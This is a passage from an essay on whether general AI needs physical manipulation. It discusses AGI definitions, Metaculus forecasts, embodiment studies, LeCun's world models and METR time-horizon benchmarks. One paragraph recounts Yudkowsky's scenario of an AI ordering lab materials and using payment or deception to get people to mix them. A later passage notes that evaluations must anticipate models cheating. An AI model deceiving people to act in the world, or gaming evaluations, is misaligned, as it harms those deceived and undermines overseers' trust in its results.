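Alan Turing came close to making this claim about people in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Two years earlier, he had imagined a machine that learned by roaming the countryside. In 1950 he instead proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, so the machine's body makes no difference. He added that a machine's lack of legs or eyes was not a major concern, citing Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education can work as long as teacher and pupil can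 communicate somehow.

In a 2008 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a well-known example of an AI acting through people. His imaginary AI has only an internet connection. It orders materials from laboratories by email, then uses payment or deception to get someone to mix them.

The claim about effects matters most to current forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a roundup of forecasts from late 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz asks when AI will be able to fully automate AI research and when it will be able to do every digital task, neither of which requires handling physical objects. He thinks fully automated AI research has a little under a 50% chance of arriving in 2027.

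### Definitions with and without hands

Some definitions of general AI make the argument unnecessary because they don't require physical skill. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems by how they compare with skilled adults at cognitive tasks. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, and a "virtuoso" is as good as the top 1%. AlphaGo counts as a virtuoso, but only in a narrow field. Physical skill makes a system more general but isn't required, though Morris's team allowed that a machine might need a body to learn some of what cognitive tasks demand.

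*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares machines with a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted abilities, including mathematics, memory, vision and hearing. A machine could get full marks without ever handling an object. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got zero for storing new long-term memories.

Rodney Brooks includes dexterity among four abilities he considers crucial to general AI. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV*, he sets AI researchers four goals: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. A six-year-old can tie shoelaces, eat with chopsticks and safely pick up a cat. Brooks refuses to turn these goals into formal tests because he expects people to game any test.

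#### Two forecasts and a model car

The forecasting website Metaculus has a question of each kind. One asks when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI. The other, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also requires a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. For both, a single system has to meet all the requirements. The dates in the table are from the second half of 2026, and each question had nearly 2,000 forecasters.

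| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass for human in typed conversation | Pass for human for two hours, exchanging text, images and audio with judges who ask hard questions |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and do well on a school mathematics exam | Average 90% on exam questions in many subjects, with no subject below 75% |
| Another mental skill | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
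| Physical skill | None | Assemble the model car |
| Median forecast | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half of forecasts | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The medians are three years and two months apart, but the model car task can't account for the whole gap, because the second question also has a stricter conversation test. Longterm Wiki listed robotics and coding as the areas where models such as OpenAI's o3 fell furthest short of the general AI criteria. Models have since become much better at programming, so the car task and the two-hour conversation probably account for most of the remaining difference.

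In another Metaculus question, forecasters gave a median estimate of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligent AI. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the date for an AI that can also build the car. Forecasters may expect superintelligence to arrive without manual dexterity. They may also just be inconsistent, since only 357 people answered this question, and adding medians is a rough method.

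In 2020, a Metaculus user called Anthony posted the question that includes the robot. Its median forecast was June 2033 in October 2025, and then moved more than two and a half years earlier in about a year, although robots improved only modestly over that time. One possible reason is that forecasters expect better reasoning to speed up robotics.

This would change the calculation for the forecaster who moved her date for human-level reasoning from 2040 to 2030 because of AlphaGo but kept 2060 for an AI that could also handle objects. She assumed that reasoning machines would not speed up robotics research. If they doubled its pace from 2030, the remaining 30 years of work would take 15, and her forecast would become 2045. So even someone who thinks general intelligence must include handling objects may have reason to care about progress in planning.

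### People who cannot move

Someone who becomes paralysed at 40 is as intelligent as before. But she spent her childhood handling things, and she keeps what she learned about weight, distance and cause. Her case shows that intelligence can continue after movement is lost, but leaves open whether it could have developed without movement.

Turing's example of Helen Keller has the same weakness. Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, and then learned language through her hands. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, held one of Keller's hands under running water while spelling "water" into the other.

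Children who have hardly ever moved are a better test. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, and in its severe forms a child may never crawl or walk. These children generally have normal intelligence. But they can still see, hear and feel, and other people help them learn about the physical world by carrying them around and bringing them things.

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment that separated seeing from moving. They raised kittens in the dark and brought them out in pairs. One kitten walked around inside a striped drum while a mechanical arm carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked learned to avoid an apparent drop, but the carried kittens didn't until they were allowed to walk freely, after which they caught up within days.

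For kittens, watching was a poor substitute for moving. The experiment doesn't show what a machine needs, because a machine can learn from sources that kittens lack, such as the internet. The evidence best supports the idea that moving is one good way to acquire some intelligence, though intelligence doesn't consist of moving well. The view that manipulation is peripheral is therefore sound as a claim about what intelligence is, but weaker as a claim about how to build it. Arvind Narayanan questions the second claim in AI as Normal Technology, because he suspects that abstract reasoning can't be learned apart from older abilities.

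### Acting through other people's hands

Aja Huang could place AlphaGo's stones because two coordinates fully describe a move in Go, and putting a stone there takes no judgement. If a surgeon talked a novice through an operation by telephone, the patient could still die even if every cut was described correctly, because surgery depends on a skill that instructions can't convey. Using a human helper only shifts the need for that skill to the helper.

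Researchers could measure how much the helper contributes by giving the same AI's instructions to beginners and to experienced technicians. If the beginners did nearly as well, the AI would have supplied most of the ability, but a large gap would mean that it came from the technicians. The result would surely vary from job to job, so the claim that a planner can use human hands would hold only for some plans.

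Brooks also objects more broadly to AlphaGo's dependence on people. He recalls a remark that Lee Sedol had the support of a cup of coffee and AlphaGo had the support of 200 engineers, who kept its processors running, restarted it when necessary, entered Lee's moves and placed its stones. Brooks calls the program a "super basket case". He wants a program that can look after itself, but he says it need not have a body, so a program that kept itself running in a data centre could meet his demand without manipulating any objects.

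Hassabis expects the next generation of AI to use specialised tools, such as AlphaFold for finding the shape of a protein. A robot arm with its own control software could be another such tool. The general system would need to know what instructions to give the arm, much as an architect does with a bricklayer. It is less clear whether this arrangement would satisfy the Metaculus rule that one unified system must do everything.

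### Effects that need no hands

AI research is the strongest example of important work that needs no physical manipulation, because its experiments run on computers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.)

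This research still depends on people who build data centres and make chips. But they already do this work, so AI can speed up research for some time before a shortage of robots matters.

In most sciences, experiments are physical. Hassabis describes an AI "co-scientist" that read decades of literature and arrived at a hypothesis about how bacteria come to resist drugs. Researchers at Imperial College London had already spent years developing the same hypothesis and confirming it by experiment. Their laboratory work made it possible to tell that the system's hypothesis was right.

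As an invented example, suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with four years spent on thinking and six on experiments and trials. If AI makes the thinking a hundred times faster, the four years shrink to about two weeks, but the project still takes just over six years, so it is only 1.7 times as fast overall. Better planning could also reduce the number of experiments, and if it halved them, the project would take about three years. Further gains would have to come from doing the physical work faster.

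Much ordinary work is physical too. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. An AI without hands could in principle take over these jobs, but they are a minority.

Whether "most effects" require physical manipulation therefore depends on the forecast. Robotics matters little for predicting how soon AI will accelerate its own development, but it does matter for predicting unemployment among nurses or builders.

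### Moving things and understanding them

A woman with both arms in plaster can direct two friends carrying a sofa upstairs. She has to understand the physical world well enough to see that the sofa will fit round the landing only if they stand it on end, and that the banister won't take its weight. She doesn't need the motor control to carry it herself. A factory robot that welds the same joint a thousand times a day has precise motor control, but it can do its job without any understanding of what it is making.

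People who argue that manipulation is peripheral often treat motor control and physical understanding as one ability. Leaving motor control out of the definition of general AI seems reasonable, but leaving out physical understanding would be much stranger, because anyone planning a building site or an evacuation needs it. Hassabis makes physical understanding a condition of general AI, and Yann LeCun has built a research programme around it.

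LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that a machine can't plan in the real world without a world model, his term for a learned model of the environment. The machine would use this model to predict the results of possible actions and choose those that best meet its goals. AlphaGo could use the rules of Go to predict the results of its moves, but a machine isn't given equivalent rules for the real world.

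LeCun also wants the machine to plan at several levels, which AlphaGo's search did not do. A person in New York who has to be in Paris tomorrow first decides to fly, then works out how to get to the airport, and only at the end deals with standing up from the chair, rather than planning the trip as a sequence of muscle movements.

Language models learn mostly from text, and LeCun thinks text contains too little about the physical world. In talks, he has compared the amount of data in that text with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. A commenter in *[Link] AlphaGo*, the 2016 LessWrong discussion, had similarly estimated 50 million seconds of video for a five-year-old.

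Counting bytes overstates how much vision teaches, because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next. LeCun answers that this regularity is what lets a system learn to predict. But people blind from birth understand rooms and staircases very well without any visual data, so a machine may not need that much video either.

LeCun claims that animals and people learn most of what they know about the world by observation, with very little interaction. This claim matters more to the question of manipulation than the rest of his argument, because if he is right, a machine could learn to understand the physical world mainly by watching it.

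Meta's V-JEPA 2, a 2025 system that LeCun helped develop, tests this idea. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video to predict what happens next. It predicts a compressed description of the scene rather than every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the movement of leaves. It then learned from 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. To plan, it tries many short sequences of movements in its model and picks the one whose predicted result is most like a photograph of the goal. It makes the first movement and plans again, much as AlphaGo searched again after every move. In laboratories that weren't in its training data, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65% to 80% of the time.

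V-JEPA 2 was trained on about 16,000 hours of video for each hour of robot recordings. This supports LeCun's view that observation can provide most of the necessary knowledge. The 62 hours of robot recordings were still essential, because the system learned from them which arm movement leads to which change in the scene. The kittens in the basket lacked this kind of experience. The tasks were also short and simple, so the result is little evidence about whether the system could plan a day's work.

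#### What a robot's failure is evidence of

Robot failures are weak evidence about general AI only when they come from motor control. A forecaster interested in reasoning can ignore it when a robot drops a glass because it has no sense of touch, but she should take it into account when the robot can't work out that it has to open the cupboard before putting the glass away.

Robots' Last Exam helps to separate these causes. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the 16 jobs with floating grippers but none with a jointed robot, so control was clearly one obstacle. It still failed the other 11 with the grippers, and many of those failures may have come from poor planning or misunderstanding the scene. So robotics provides some of the best tests of planning in the physical world, even for someone who doesn't care whether general AI can manipulate objects.

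### Long tasks without a body

Evidence about planning also comes from systems that only use a computer. The best-known measure of such work is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster than the person.

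METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs an AI model on the same tasks, usually six times each. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. A curve of this type has the form

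P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If k were 1 and h were 27 hours, the model would complete 90% of three-hour tasks, 80% of seven-hour tasks and 20% of tasks that take a person 108 hours.

The 50% success rate is partly an average over tasks of different kinds. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

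In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

The 27-hour figure is imprecise. METR's earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is one reason it needed longer ones. The human times are also uncertain. For the older tasks, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the true correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Even a 60% cut would leave about 11 hours, and growth at the same rate would make up for it in less than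 five months.

#### How far the results carry over to real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites differences that METR itself had listed: a computer has to be able to score each task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom do lasting harm. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers.

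OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a comparison with real work, using tasks that the company's own researchers gave to AI agents.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

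These scores are far below what a 27-hour horizon would suggest. On the simple curve above, they correspond to a horizon of a little under an hour in March and about three hours in October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do on real work, and that the gap is growing. He is right about the level. The growth is less clear, because a rise from one hour to three in seven months means doubling every four to five months, which is only somewhat slower than METR's rate. (Naam looked at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, where he found much slower growth.)

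The hours also differ because METR's professionals start without any knowledge of the project, while an OpenAI researcher may know it well and get more done in the same time. A task that takes three hours at OpenAI could therefore take METR's professionals much longer. This would explain part of the ninefold gap, but probably not all of it.

#### Whether long tasks show planning

METR's long tasks have parts that depend on each other, so success requires more than a series of unconnected skills. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately. In debugging a complicated system, by contrast, each repair may reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

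Completing longer tasks does not necessarily require much planning, in the sense of working out consequences beforehand. Suppose a task consists of ten-minute steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A one-hour task has six steps, and a model completes half of such tasks if it gets each step right 89% of the time. A 27-hour task has 162 steps, so completing half of those requires getting each step right 99.6% of the time. A model could therefore go from a one-hour horizon to a 27-hour horizon by making fewer mistakes, without looking any further ahead.

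Real agents can also correct mistakes. A programmer can write something, run the tests, read the error message and try again. A patient programmer can finish a long task this way without ever thinking more than one step ahead. A Go player can't take a move back, so AlphaGo had to foresee problems. METR's tasks seldom penalise errors, so they test foresight less well than their length suggests. ARC-AGI-3 tests it better because it penalises wasted moves.

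Planning probably still explains part of the growth. Trial and error becomes very slow when the consequences of an early choice appear only after many hours of work, and a model that chose a bad design would often have to start again. METR could find out how much planning contributes by comparing tasks of equal length that differ in whether an agent can undo its early decisions. A model that relied on trial and error would do much worse on the tasks where it couldn't undo them.

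Some of METR's newer tasks come closer to testing foresight. In one, models had to design new ways to evaluate AI. A good designer has to anticipate how a future model might cheat and whether researchers will learn anything useful from the results, and no computer can immediately check these predictions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that the best models had improved within a year from clearly below METR's standard to around the borderline.

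None of this work requires physical manipulation, so better robots wouldn't help a model that designs poor evaluations or chooses the wrong research question. A forecaster who excludes manipulation from general AI therefore can't treat robotics as the only missing capability. She also has to consider how well models plan when nobody can check the result quickly, and a horizon measured on checkable software tasks is only partial evidence of that.
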